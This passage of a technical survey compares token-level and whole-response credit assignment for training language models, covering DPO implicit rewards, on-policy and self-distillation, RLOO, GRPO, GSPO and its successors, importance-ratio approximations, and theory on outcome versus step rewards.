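*TokenRatio* defends its method by arguing that it compares growing prefixes rather than isolated words, and that the correction keeps a single token from being blamed for everything before it. On this view, the token preferences are a useful approximation, not a description of how people judge. The benchmark results support their usefulness. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of pairs, the Llama averages fell by about 3 points but stayed above DPO's result with clean labels. However, that experiment tests mistakes about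 whole responses. Shifting the rejected responses by a few tokens would test more directly whether the gains depend on matching tokens by position. If the gains stayed the same, they would have little to do with that matching.

### When the log-ratios give the wrong credit

At the exact optimum, a DPO model's log-ratios are unique, because the probabilities of all possible responses determine the probability of every next token. Moving reward from "Paris" to the full stop changes $V^*$ by just enough to leave the log-ratios unchanged. But real datasets contain only a few responses to each prompt, and these do not determine how the model divides a response's total log-ratio among its tokens.

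In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, training could create the required gap of 1 by lowering the probability of the full stop after "Lyon" from 0.90 to 0.12 and changing nothing else. The model would write "Lyon" as often as before, but would then usually continue the sentence. In its log-ratios, the whole penalty would fall on the full stop.

Gradient descent is unlikely to find that solution here because more likely tokens get a weaker push, 0.1 for the full stop compared with 0.8 for "Lyon". But a harmless, unusual word with a probability of 0.05 also gets a stronger push than a false word with a probability of 0.5. Only other examples in which the unusual word appears in preferred responses can correct this.

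The dependence on exact wording that Razin and colleagues found in implicit reward models makes the problem worse. They analysed one training step with the model's internal representations held fixed. For an explicit reward model, the step changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_w - h_l)$$

where $h$ is the representation of a whole response. If the new response has a similar meaning to the preferred one, its reward usually rises. For an implicit reward, the effect of the preferred response is instead a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response, in which the similarity of their contexts has the coefficient

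$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p_b(a) - p_a(b) + \sum_v p_a(v)\, p_b(v)$$

Here $a$ is a token in the new response, $b$ is one in the preferred response, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the next-token distributions in their contexts. Suppose that after "The capital is", the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "the" a probability of 0.2. If the preferred response continues with "Paris", the coefficient is $1 - 0.8 - 0.8 + 0.68 = 0.08$ for "Paris" and $0 - 0.2 - 0.8 + 0.68 = -0.32$ for "the". So "the" loses four times as much log-probability as "Paris" gains, even though it could begin "the city of Paris", which is an equally good answer.

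Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses, an implicit reward model trained this way stays at exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens, however long it trains. This is an extreme case, because real training also changes the representations. The researchers also tested whether the gap came from the reference policy or from using representations of unfinished text, and neither explained it.

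With a method like RTO, the policy may learn phrasings that were missing from the DPO model's training comparisons. The DPO model's token rewards could then be wrong even for good responses. Still, after training on general chat, implicit rewards were more accurate than explicit rewards on mathematics and code. Using implicit rewards only for shaping also limits the damage from errors, because even bad shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged, although they can slow learning.

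### Targets from a stronger model

On-policy distillation gets its token-level information from a model that is already better than the learner. The learner writes a response, and the teacher computes its own next-token distribution at every position of that response. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

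where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $D$ is a divergence. If $D$ is the KL divergence, each term is a cross-entropy minus a constant. This is the imitation loss applied to the learner's own text, with the teacher's whole distribution as the target. Unlike a human demonstration, a teacher that gives "the" a probability of 0.2 and "Lyon" almost none also indicates which alternatives to "Paris" are acceptable. Training on the learner's own text reduces exposure bias as well.

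Another version reverses the two distributions in the KL divergence and treats the result as a reward. *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (2026) gives each sampled token the advantage

$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If the learner gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.01, drawing "Lyon" has an advantage of −3.0. If their probabilities for "Paris" are 0.80 and 0.99, respectively, drawing "Paris" has an advantage of +0.21. The same paper warns that these raw values can make gradients explode, since a token gets an enormous penalty when the teacher gives it almost no probability.

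On-policy distillation is closely related to implicit rewards. If RTO drops its reward model and sets $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, it becomes on-policy distillation with the DPO model as the teacher. *DualOPSD* (2026) describes a method called Direct-OPD, which takes a weak model before and after reinforcement learning and uses the log-ratio between the two versions to reward another model's tokens.

In theory, learning can be much faster when the true reward for each token is known. Zhong and colleagues define a token's reward as its log-probability under a strong model and assume that this model gives some response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, where $A$ is the vocabulary size. Finding the best response of $H$ tokens then takes at most about $A^{\xi+1}$ tries with token rewards, but $A^H$ with one score per response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and $\xi = 1$, the search with token rewards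 takes at most about 2.5 billion tries, however long the response is. Zhong and colleagues use this result to argue for token-level RLHF, but such rewards come from a teacher model's probabilities and are not revealed by preference data.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) points out a limitation: developers need a better model to act as the teacher. They also need that model's token probabilities, which are often unavailable, according to *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026). A teacher that splits text into different tokens causes further difficulties.

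### The same model as its own teacher

Self-distillation avoids the need for a stronger model by giving an ordinary one more information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their method SDPO. The model answers a question, a checker returns feedback $f$, and the software adds the feedback to the prompt and recomputes the probabilities of the original answer. The feedback can be an error message or a correct solution from another attempt at the same question. The loss is

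$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

with the second distribution held fixed during the update. A token's advantage is therefore the log-ratio of its probabilities with and without the feedback. In one example, the model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The log-ratios were close to zero except around the part of the code that set the end of the range.

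If the version with feedback were an exact model of successful answers, the log-ratio would be $\log V(s_{t+1}) - \log V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the chance of success. "Paris" would get $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$. A real model only approximates this, so the advantages are biased as estimates of how to maximize expected reward, as Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge. GRPO's uniform advantages are unbiased in that sense.

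With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 131 programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO and 27.9% before training. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the generated responses.

The researchers also tested science questions and tool use, where the checker only marked answers right or wrong. Correct attempts served as feedback on failed ones. Over five tasks and two models, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67% after five hours of training. Almost all of that difference came from chemistry, where one model scored 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. On the other four tasks, SDPO averaged 67.4% and GRPO 67.1%, and GRPO scored higher in biology with both models. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

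Part of SDPO's gain in programming comes from the extra information in the feedback, not from token-level credit. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its advantages into one number per response. Assigning credit separately to the most likely token at each position improved the result further, and doing this for the 100 most likely tokens improved it most.

SDPO's performance depends on how well the model can use feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it did worse than GRPO. Mixing the two methods' advantage estimates helped the smallest Qwen3 model. Training could also become unstable because the teacher changes along with the learner. Using the current model as its own teacher gave at best 36.1% on the programming problems before training diverged. A frozen copy of the starting model gave 48.8%, and a slowly updated average gave 49.3%.

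Training on the learner's own text also mattered. SFT on successful new solutions written by the model with feedback gave an accuracy of 42.7%, although it took twice as many generated responses.

A teacher that has seen the solution can also favour tokens that the learner has no basis for choosing. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) therefore uses the difference between the teacher's and learner's distributions only to set the size of each token's update, while the checker's reward determines the direction. *DualOPSD* applies the teacher's targets to a response only when the checker and the teacher agree on whether that response should become more or less likely.

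SDPO can also use written criticism from an AI judge as feedback, which would suit requests for advice or prose. Hübotter and colleagues' main experiments used test results and correct solutions instead. After training on programming, the model's score on difficult general requests in a newer version of Arena-Hard fell from 14.0% to 12.3% with SDPO and to 12.0% with GRPO.

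## Treating the whole response as the unit of optimization

The methods so far give each token its own reward, weight or target. Developers can instead reward the complete response and optimize it as one unit. This works only if training can handle both the noise from giving every token the same score and responses generated by a slightly older copy of the model.

### Plain REINFORCE on whole responses

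Ahmadian and colleagues argue that imitation training makes the noise in REINFORCE's updates tolerable. They point out that REINFORCE got its reputation for failing on text from models with random or weak starting parameters. A model that has been through pretraining and SFT puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates vary much less. PPO's value function reduces noise but adds some bias, which they think is a bad trade for such a model.

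To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO at four values of $\lambda$. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the value function is only a baseline, and fell with each lower value (0.95, 0.5 and 0). This result fits their explanation, though a poor value function would produce the same pattern even if the noise were large.

Their preferred method is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). The policy writes $k$ responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each one is the average reward of the others:

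$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x, y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response. If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1 and the others have $-1/3$ each.

GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those in the datasets:

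| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, response as one action | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient, token as action | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The second and third rows are the best test of the unit of optimization. Their win rates differ by at most 3 points, and with 1,000 test prompts, each has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Treating the response as one action therefore didn't hurt win rates, but it didn't clearly improve them either. RLOO's larger lead comes from having several responses to compare. PPO's result with Llama looks like a failed run, because its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO.

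RLOO also did better than RAFT, which generates several responses and trains the model to imitate the best one. With the Pythia models, RLOO with two responses per prompt earned about as much reward as RAFT with four, or more. Adding random noise to the rewards hurt RAFT more, since noise can change which response ranks first and RAFT trains only on that response.

Ahmadian and colleagues did not use human judges for the final comparison or study over-optimization of the reward model. Their models also wrote short responses. Learning from a single score for the whole response is much easier with sixty tokens than with the tens of thousands that a reasoning model may write.

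### One advantage per group member

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also replaces the value function with a comparison among responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

and every token in the response gets it. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, in the same proportion as RLOO's.

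Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt influences the update. Suppose a reward model gives two responses scores of 2.00 and 2.02. Their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 4. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the response scored 2.02 only 50.5% of the time. This matters less with a pass/fail checker, because two responses get different scores only when one passes and the other fails.

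Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to a policy gradient method that uses the current policy's true value function. This result supports GRPO's baseline, but it doesn't provide a way to assign credit to individual tokens.

### Responses from an older policy

Generating long responses is slow, so developers usually sample a large batch, split it into parts and update the policy on each part in turn. After the first update, the remaining responses come from an outdated version of the policy.

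Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy answered "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" the rest, while the current one answers "Paris" 88% of the time. An old "Paris" sample then has a weight of 1.1 and an old "Lyon" sample a weight of 0.6. With a reward of 1 for "Paris" and 0 for "Lyon", the weighted average over the old samples is $0.8 \times 1.1 = 0.88$, which is the current policy's accuracy.

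For a response of many tokens, the correct weight is the product of all the token ratios. GRPO, like PPO, instead applies each token's ratio $r_{i,t}$ to that token alone. It maximizes the average, over all the responses in a group, of

$$\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. A token in a good response stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as it was when the batch was sampled, and a token in a bad response stops once it is less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as probable.

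This creates another granularity mismatch, because the reward applies to the whole response, while the correction applies to each token separately. The mismatch hardly mattered in the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, where clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and training went slightly better without it. It mattered more with longer responses and larger models.

### Token ratios as a first-order approximation

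Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, worked out when token-level correction is good enough. Let $\mu$ be the policy that sampled the responses, and write each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. The true objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{seq}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(x,y)\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\right]$$

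Multiplying out the product gives 1, plus the sum of the $\delta_t$, plus terms such as $\delta_1\delta_2$. If every $\delta_t$ is small, those last terms are smaller still. Dropping them leaves

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the token ratios plus a constant. Constants disappear from the gradient, so

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}_{\text{seq}} \approx \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

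which is REINFORCE with one ratio per token. For 100 tokens with equal ratios, the approximation works out as follows:

| Ratio of each token | Exact product | First-order estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 1.01 | 2.70 | 2 |

In practice, the ratios lie on both sides of 1 and partly cancel. If they alternate between 1.01 and 0.99, the product is 0.995 and the estimate is 1.

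These numbers slightly understate the approximation's error in training, which uses gradients. The exact gradient multiplies each token's term by the product of all the tokens' ratios, while the token-level gradient multiplies it by only that token's ratio. At a per-token ratio of 1.001, the factors are 1.105 and 1.001, an error of about 10%. At 1.01, they are 2.70 and 1.01. An error common to all responses would only change the step size, but the product varies between responses, so some get too much influence and others too little.

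The approximation is valid only if the current policy and the sampling policy are close, and Zheng, Lin and colleagues split the gap between them into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The probability a model assigns to a response can differ between generation and training for two reasons. Developers generate text with fast inference software and compute gradients with different software, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. The parameters can also change after the response is generated, which is called staleness.

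### Keeping the approximation valid

The researchers tested these conditions on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few small subsets of its parameters, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to different experts and sharply change its probability. The researchers trained the model on 4,096 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 or 0, allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response, and tested it on 90 competition problems. They deliberately made the numerical discrepancy large by using 8-bit numbers for generation and 16-bit numbers for training.

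With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method and scored highest. Dividing each response's loss by its length, as GRPO does, lowered the scores but didn't destabilize training. The ratios corrected only the numerical discrepancy here, but leaving them out made training collapse quickly.

With two or more updates per batch, training also needed clipping and Routing Replay, a technique in which the update reuses the experts selected earlier. With two or four updates, leaving out either one made training collapse early. The drawback of Routing Replay is that it trains the model with experts it might no longer select.

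In a further experiment, Zheng, Lin and colleagues started from three versions of a smaller Qwen model, each fine-tuned on the outputs of a different strong model: Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-0528 or gpt-oss-120b. After long reinforcement learning, all three reached about the same score. They conclude that the details of this initial fine-tuning, or "cold start", deserve less attention than reinforcement learning. The result suggests that the choice among good teachers matters little, but it doesn't show that imitation is dispensable, because the experiment included no version without that stage.

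In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept GRPO's clipping but removed the ratio as a weight on the gradient, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained almost as well on arithmetic puzzles. Training became unstable when they removed the clipping and kept the weight. They dropped the correction for staleness when there was little to correct, since they made only two updates per batch. The Qwen team, whose finding about ratios this seems to contradict, dropped the correction for a large numerical discrepancy.

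They also found that GRPO with one update per batch improved at first and then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the ratio always being 1, which means clipping never takes effect and nothing limits how far the policy moves. Another possible cause, given what happened in the Qwen team's runs, is an uncorrected discrepancy between the two kinds of software. The paper's remedy is to ignore responses whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability above 0.86. This was stable in the same setting, and in ordinary training it matched GRPO in about 18% less time.

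### One ratio per response

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, published five months before the paper on first-order approximation, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) of the Qwen team proposed abandoning token ratios on the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". They call GRPO's objective ill-posed because it bases each weight on a single token drawn from each next-token distribution, which they say adds noise without correcting anything. That argument is too strong, since an importance weight is correct on average even with one sample per context. The error in a token ratio comes from leaving out the tokens before it.

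Their method, GSPO, keeps GRPO's advantages but uses one ratio per response:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log r_{i,t}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

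The exponent $1/T_i$ turns the product into a geometric mean. Without it, changes in a few tokens could change the ratio sharply, and each response length would need its own clipping range. If one token in a 100-token response doubles in probability, the product is 2 but $s_i$ is only 1.007. The clipping range therefore has to be narrow. Zheng, Liu and colleagues allowed ratios from 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for individual tokens in GRPO. When a response crosses its limit, all of its tokens are excluded from the update. Within each remaining response, all tokens have equal weight.

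On another fine-tuned version of the same 30-billion-parameter base model, with four updates per batch, GSPO scored higher than GRPO in mathematics and programming with the same amount of computation. GSPO also converged without Routing Replay, which GRPO needed. After one update, about 10% of the experts chosen for a response had changed. This made individual token ratios fluctuate widely, but the probability of the whole response was much steadier. The Qwen team later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

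GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. Zheng, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy, but the strict limit may also help by keeping stale responses out. By December the same team was using token ratios and token-level clipping again, together with Routing Replay, and reported that this worked well enough. "Ill-posed" therefore seems too harsh a description of GRPO's objective, since a token-level objective can usefully approximate the sequence-level objective if the policy being trained stays close to the one that generated the responses.

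### What the normalized ratio leaves out

Several papers from 2026 object that GSPO's ratio is not a correct importance weight. *VESPO* (2026) shows that for responses of length $T$, the ratio corrects the samples towards a mixture of the old policy $\mu$ and the current policy $\pi$, proportional to $\mu^{1-1/T}\pi^{1/T}$. This mixture equals the current policy at $T = 1$ but approaches the old one as $T$ grows, so long responses get almost no correction.

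*ReSPO* (2026) makes the same point with two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 2,000, that both have an average log-ratio of 0.001. Their true weights are 1.105 and 7.39, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.001. ReSPO and VESPO instead apply a fixed function to the full product to limit extreme values. VESPO's function is $W^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-W)}$, where $W$ is the product and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

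The effect of the clipping limit depends on length in the same way. At the upper limit of 1.0004, a 100-token response can become 1.04 times as probable before GSPO drops it, a 1,000-token response 1.5 times and a 10,000-token response 55 times. Weights this close to 1 correct very little, so GSPO probably works mainly by discarding responses that have drifted too far. That would agree with Zhang, Kim and colleagues' finding that clipping matters more than the correction.

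Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, criticize the clipping for wasting data, because a response over the limit loses all its tokens, including those whose probabilities have barely changed. The clipping can also miss drift partway through a response. If the first 100 tokens have ratios of 1.01 and the next 100 have ratios of $1/1.01$, then $s_i$ is exactly 1, even though the current policy is 2.7 times as likely as the old one to have written the first 100 tokens.

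*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that GSPO keeps GRPO's division by length, which favours brevity because each token of a short correct answer gets a stronger push than each token of a long one. In GRPO, wrong answers roughly offset this by pushing in the opposite direction. The paper argues that GSPO's clipping lets correct answers dominate the gradient, so responses tend to keep getting shorter.

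### Ratios for the text so far

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, propose a ratio between the two extremes. For the update at token $t$, they multiply the ratios up to that token:

$$\rho_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} r_i$$

$\rho_t$ is how much more likely the current policy is than the old one to have reached this point and chosen this token. The ratios for later tokens average exactly 1 over the old policy's continuations, so including them would add noise without reducing bias. The researchers prove that the resulting gradient is unbiased and that $\rho_t$ varies less than the product of the ratios for the whole response.

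The proof assumes that a token's advantage depends only on the text up to that token. The paper's algorithm, CTPO, doesn't meet this condition because it gives every token the advantage of the whole response, as GRPO does. The old policy wrote the rest of the response, so the credit for an early token partly reflects how well the old policy would finish from there. Removing that bias would require the full product or a good value function.

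The logarithm of $\rho_t$ typically drifts in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, so CTPO widens the clipping range for the logarithm at the same rate. With the published settings, the upper limit on $\rho_t$ is 1.65 at token 100 and about 87 at token 8,000. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8% with the widening range and 55.7% with a fixed one, but about three quarters of that difference came from one competition, AIME 2025.

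TAPO, the method of Cai and colleagues, uses the same prefix product but takes its $t$-th root, as GSPO does for the whole response, so it also gives up exact correction. When Cai and colleagues tried the exact product, training was unstable. They allowed responses of up to 20,000 tokens, against 8,000 for CTPO, which may be why the exact product worked for CTPO but not for them. Taking the root averages $t$ log-ratios, and this average varies less as $t$ grows, so TAPO's limits tighten along the response, from 0.2 to GSPO's range. *EPIC* (2026) also combines prefix correction with limits that depend on position.

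Average scores from studies that compared GSPO with GRPO and a newer method are:

| Study, model size and task | GRPO | GSPO | Newer method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 4B, mathematics with code execution | 43.2 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 14B, mathematics with code execution | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.8 |
| Cai and colleagues, 8B, mathematics | 27.7 | 35.1 | 41.0 |
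| Cai and colleagues, 8B, programming | 52.4 | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| Lin and colleagues, 7B, mathematics | 30.9 | 31.3 | 32.6 |
| Lin and colleagues, 14B, mathematics | 41.5 | 42.3 | 44.0 |

The last two rows come from *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which combines GSPO's ratio with an average over all the tokens in a group and a selective KL penalty. GSPO beat GRPO in every row, but by less than 1.5 points in four of the six.

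Other results in the same studies make it doubtful that the unit of correction is decisive. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a method with no importance ratio scored 31.9 and 42.2, about the same as GSPO. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, RIPO, a token-level method with a different clipping rule, scored 40.5 in mathematics, half a point below TAPO. That gap means little because they tested the best checkpoint of each run on small sets of competition problems.

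All the experiments on GSPO and its successors described here used tasks with checkable answers. The whole-response results from human preference data come from Ahmadian and colleagues, who used short responses and had GPT-4 judge them. Stable optimization would not remove a learned reward model's errors, and might give the policy more time to exploit them.

### How much information is lost without step rewards

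Even perfect optimization might need far more data if the feedback covers only whole responses. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this need not be so. They consider a fixed dataset of attempts, each with $H$ steps and only a total reward. The learner fits step rewards so that their sums match the totals, then trains a policy on them. For $n$ attempts and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the error in a policy's estimated value is, with probability $1 - \delta$, at most on the order of

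$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often that state-action pair appears in the data. Learning from step rewards depends on the same $C$, so outcome feedback requires more data by at most a factor polynomial in $H$. The fitted step rewards need not match the true ones, since some errors in dividing credit among steps cancel in the total, as they do with token rewards learned from preferences.

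A maze shows why this is surprising. Suppose it has 20 junctions in a row, each with two corridors that rejoin before the next junction. The data come from random walks, and the new policy always takes the better corridor. It takes each good corridor twice as often as the random walks do, so $C = 2$. But it follows its complete route $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as often. Earlier analyses depended on the larger number. The proof avoids it because many routes pass through the same junction, and comparing their totals shows what each part of a route contributes.

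In text generation, the state is everything written so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. For the last token, $C$ is therefore the ratio for the complete response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage condition essentially reduces to the old one for token-level language models. Their exponential improvement therefore applies to tasks such as robotics, not to ordinary text generation.

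A KL penalty can still keep coverage manageable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the optimal policy makes no response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as the reference policy does, regardless of length. Outcome feedback is therefore easiest to learn from when the imitation-trained model already gives good responses a reasonable probability.

The same paper also supports creating step rewards from outcomes. If the learner can restart from any intermediate point and see how the attempts end, the advantage of each step under any policy can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best. Using the expected final reward after each step instead can lead to a worse policy, just as adding up prefix scores can.

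Learning from outcome rewards can be harder when the learner has to explore for itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under a similar coverage condition. But it also describes a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on $d$ parameters, where the number of attempts needed is proportional to $d^2$ with step rewards and exponential in $d$ with outcome rewards. The simplified language model of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu had a comparable gap when its base model did no better than guessing.
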